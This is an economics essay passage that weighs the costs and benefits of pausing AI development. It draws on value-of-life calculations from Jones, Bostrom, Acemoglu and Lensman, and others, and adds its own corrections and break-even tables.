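American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. The number comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

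Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than American output per person of about $85,000. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year, provided the money removed the whole risk. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

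Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back on economic activity when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Estimates of the risk from AI are often much higher. In one survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But the comparison is loose, as Jones accepts, and nobody has shown that 4% was the right amount to give up. The 0.3% is also roughly the share of people who died despite the precautions, so it doesn't measure how many deaths the cutbacks prevented.

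Jones then builds a model in which people spend money on safety for about ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The risk depends on spending x:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In the main case, the risk with no spending (δ₀) is 1%, the share of it that money can remove (φ) is a half, and the effectiveness of spending (α) is set so that a full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. In the model, the best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year. Across 10 million simulations with other inputs, the average is 8.1%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in 65% of them, and spending nothing is best in 33%, mostly where the risk is low or money does little to reduce it.

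These recommendations look much too high. In the main case, removing all the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 158%. The January 2025 draft seems to count ten years of lower consumption as one. If all ten years count, the first dollar spent buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend in the main case is zero. Some spending would then be worthwhile in roughly 15% of the simulations instead of 67%.

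The claim that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases depends on how much risk the money removes. If safety spending were ten times as effective as in Jones's main case, optimal spending in the corrected model would again be about 2% of GDP a year. The exchange rate of $100,000 per percentage point of risk doesn't depend on the model and can be applied directly to a pause.

### A break-even for a two-year pause

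A loss of $6 trillion is about $17,600 for each of 340 million Americans. The pause pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by

$17,600 / $10,000,000 = 0.18 percentage points

A fall from 5% to 4.8% would be enough. The table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Cost | Required cut in risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Middle estimate | $6 trillion | 0.18 |
| Low case | $1.5 trillion | 0.04 |
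| High case | $49 trillion | 1.4 |
| Middle estimate, plus delayed medicine that never catches up | $25 trillion | 0.74 |
| Middle estimate, with a life valued at $5 million | $6 trillion | 0.35 |
| Middle estimate, with a catastrophe that kills one person in ten | $6 trillion | 1.8 |
| Middle estimate, with future people tripling the stakes | $6 trillion | 0.06 |
| No AI agents until 2045 (Sytsma's 1.2 to 2.8 years of GDP) | $36–84 trillion | 1.1–2.5 |

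The medical row adds the earlier $19 trillion illustration, in which future models double the rate at which life expectancy rises. The row on future people uses Jones's version with "modest" altruism, which counts one future population as large as today's.

Whether a pause can cut risk by 0.18 percentage points depends on the starting risk. That cut would remove about 2% of a 10% risk, or 18% of a 1% risk. Anyone who puts the total risk at 0.1% should reject the pause on these numbers, because even eliminating that risk would cut it by only 0.1 points.

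Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. In Gan's scenario, the final model's monthly danger has to fall 57-fold to meet a strict safety limit. That requires nearly six halvings, each taking about three months with all of a company's computing power on safety. The cautious policy described earlier, which deprives customers of 13% of five years' services, leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe even if research is only just productive enough to meet the limit, compared with 75% at full speed. That 67-point fall is hundreds of times what the middle estimate requires, but both the 75% and the speed of safety research are the AI Futures Project's judgements. A pause also does not remove the danger from models already in use.

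Postponing a catastrophe has some value even if the pause does nothing to prevent it. Jones values a year of life at about $250,000. In the middle estimate, developers make up half the lost time, so the pause postpones dangerous AI by about a year. With a 7% chance of catastrophe, that extra year is worth about $17,500 per person, almost exactly the cost of the pause. People who put the risk well above 7% could support the pause without expecting any safety progress, unless they also expect AI to save many lives soon.

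### More income and longer lives

These sums value every dollar equally, however rich people become. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, extra consumption is worth less to richer people:

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

Here c is consumption relative to today's American average, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead. When γ is 2, the formula with Jones's numbers becomes 7 − 1/c. A year of life scores 6 at today's consumption, 6.5 at twice that, and 6.9 at ten times that. The score stays below 7 however rich people become, and death scores zero. On this scale, going from today's living standard to infinite wealth justifies at most a one-in-seven risk of death. That limit falls to about 7% after allowing for the ordinary growth that would happen without AI.

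Longer lives don't lose value in the same way. If AI halves the ordinary death rate, it offsets some of the extinction risk, because both change people's chances of being alive. Jones considers AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year, with and without a fall in the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. That fall would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The first two columns of figures show the largest extinction risk worth taking to have this AI rather than never have it. The last two use the same equations for a full two-year delay, starting from a low risk.

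| γ | Largest acceptable risk, higher income only | Largest acceptable risk, with longer lives | Cut that pays for a two-year delay, higher income only | Cut that pays for a two-year delay, with longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.4 points | 1.3 points |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 0.2 points | 1.1 points |

Economists mostly use values of γ above 1. When γ is 2, even growth of 10% a year is a fairly weak reason to hurry, but doubling life expectancy roughly triples the risk reduction needed to justify a delay. Better medicine is therefore a stronger argument against a pause than faster GDP growth.

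Jones's cutoffs leave out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include a six-month pause that cuts the yearly extinction risk from running AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI brings growth of 30% a year. The pause helps only if extra consumption keeps much of its value as people get richer, and either the risk falls to 0.9% or people discount the future lightly. Otherwise it does slight harm. When extra consumption loses value quickly, the planner in the model runs AI only briefly before switching it off, so a pause has less total risk to reduce. A government that doubts it could switch AI off later has more to gain from pausing first.

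### Adopting slowly while learning

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a promising technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster reveals that the new one is harmful, some industries can't switch back.

Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. Suppose people start with a 50% belief that the technology is harmful, and that a harmful technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. After ten years without a disaster the belief falls to 27%, and after twenty to 12%. The best plan is to use the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then extend it to others as confidence in its safety grows. Companies adopt it too quickly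 if they ignore some of the harm to everyone else. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use in each industry or, failing that, banning it in the most dangerous industries until the risk is low enough.

In this model, faster improvement can justify slower adoption for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when output grows quickly, so much of its value lies in the distant future that a short delay gives up only a small share of the total. Governments may therefore be wrong to treat larger potential gains as a reason to rush, provided the harm does grow with the technology's abilities.

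The model fits pacing better than a pause. It assumes that the technology keeps improving regardless of what anyone does, and that people learn about its dangers without using it widely. If frontier development halted, researchers would have only today's models to study, so two years without incident would be weak evidence that stronger models are safe.

### The people who die while others wait

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and disease. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that superintelligence might save many of them, and compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only people who are already alive, and assumes they would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, the life expectancy of someone who keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old.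 Launching at once then raises average life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the risk that everyone dies, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

Comparing launching now with never launching is little help in judging a pause, so Bostrom also calculates how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk each year.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
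|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting another year is roughly worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by a larger proportion than the share of people who die that year. If a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, the chance of success rises from 80% to 82% after one year, a proportional gain of 2.5%. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people also die each year, because 40 years of life expectancy is treated as a constant death rate of one in 40. The best delay is therefore only eight months.

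But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's 8.2 billion people a year. The model overstates deaths from short delays more than threefold, because most people with 40 years left are very unlikely to die soon. With a death rate of 1% a year, which allows for today's population growing older, the best delay in this example rises from eight months to more than eight years. A 3% discount rate lengthens the original eight months to 2.6 years, but if AI also makes life twice as good, the best delay falls to zero.

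Delay could still lead to a great many deaths. About 124 million people, or 1.5% of everyone alive, die in two years. If superintelligence would have saved them all, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points to save as many lives. Jones's equations give a similar figure, 1.3 points, when they include longer lives. The 1.5-point estimate is probably too high for the first years after a launch, because new treatments need trials and factories.

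Bostrom thinks a pause would do most good late, once developers have a system they can test but haven't yet released it widely. His paper assumes that safety research would then go very fast for a few months, and it often recommends a pause of a few months to a little over a year. If that is right, a state that pauses too early could use up the political support it needs to pause when it would help most. But the fast progress may not happen, and a government that waits for it has to recognise the right moment and be able to stop development. Bostrom also warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, or could exempt military work and push development there.

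Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations and ignores what people actually want. He expects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He would require at least the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic worries that people will quote it in favour of acceleration even though it assumes away most moral and practical problems. The reply is that the interests of existing people are one part of a fuller moral view, and that the paper doesn't claim to give the final answer.

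The objection about preferences weakens the 97% figure most. At that level of risk, there is a 97% chance that everyone loses their remaining decades and a 3% chance that everyone gains centuries. Bostrom accepts that few people would even take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Leaving out future generations matters much more for deciding what governments ought to do than for predicting what they will do, since they mostly act for living voters.

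### Why one state's sum differs from the world's

The break-even of 0.18 points counts only American lives, although a lower risk of extinction protects everybody. A planner who valued all 8.2 billion lives at $10 million each would accept the same $6 trillion loss for a 0.007-point cut in risk, a twenty-fourth as much. If other countries paused too, the planner would have to add their losses. But governments that count only their own citizens will give up less for safety than that planner would.

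A state that pauses alone also removes less risk, because its rivals continue. Suppose a joint pause would cut the risk by 1 point and an American pause alone would cut it by 0.1. The joint pause would be worth $34 trillion to Americans and the lone pause $3.4 trillion, which is less than the $6 trillion it would cost, even before counting any loss of military position. A government could therefore reasonably refuse to pause alone and still be eager for an agreement.

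Poorer countries may need a larger cut in risk to accept the same percentage loss of income. With γ at 2, Jones's formula values a year of life at six years' consumption for the average American, but at only two and a half for someone who consumes half as much. However, the earlier IMF figures suggest that the poorest countries would lose a smaller share of their output from a delay. On Bostrom's reasoning, a country with an old population has more reason to want superintelligence soon, because older people are less likely to live through a long wait.

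Leaders may also have personal reasons to hurry. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent can be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who want to survive should accept even more risk. Better safety techniques could then tempt such actors to launch systems they would otherwise have considered too dangerous, which would offset some of the protection those techniques provide.
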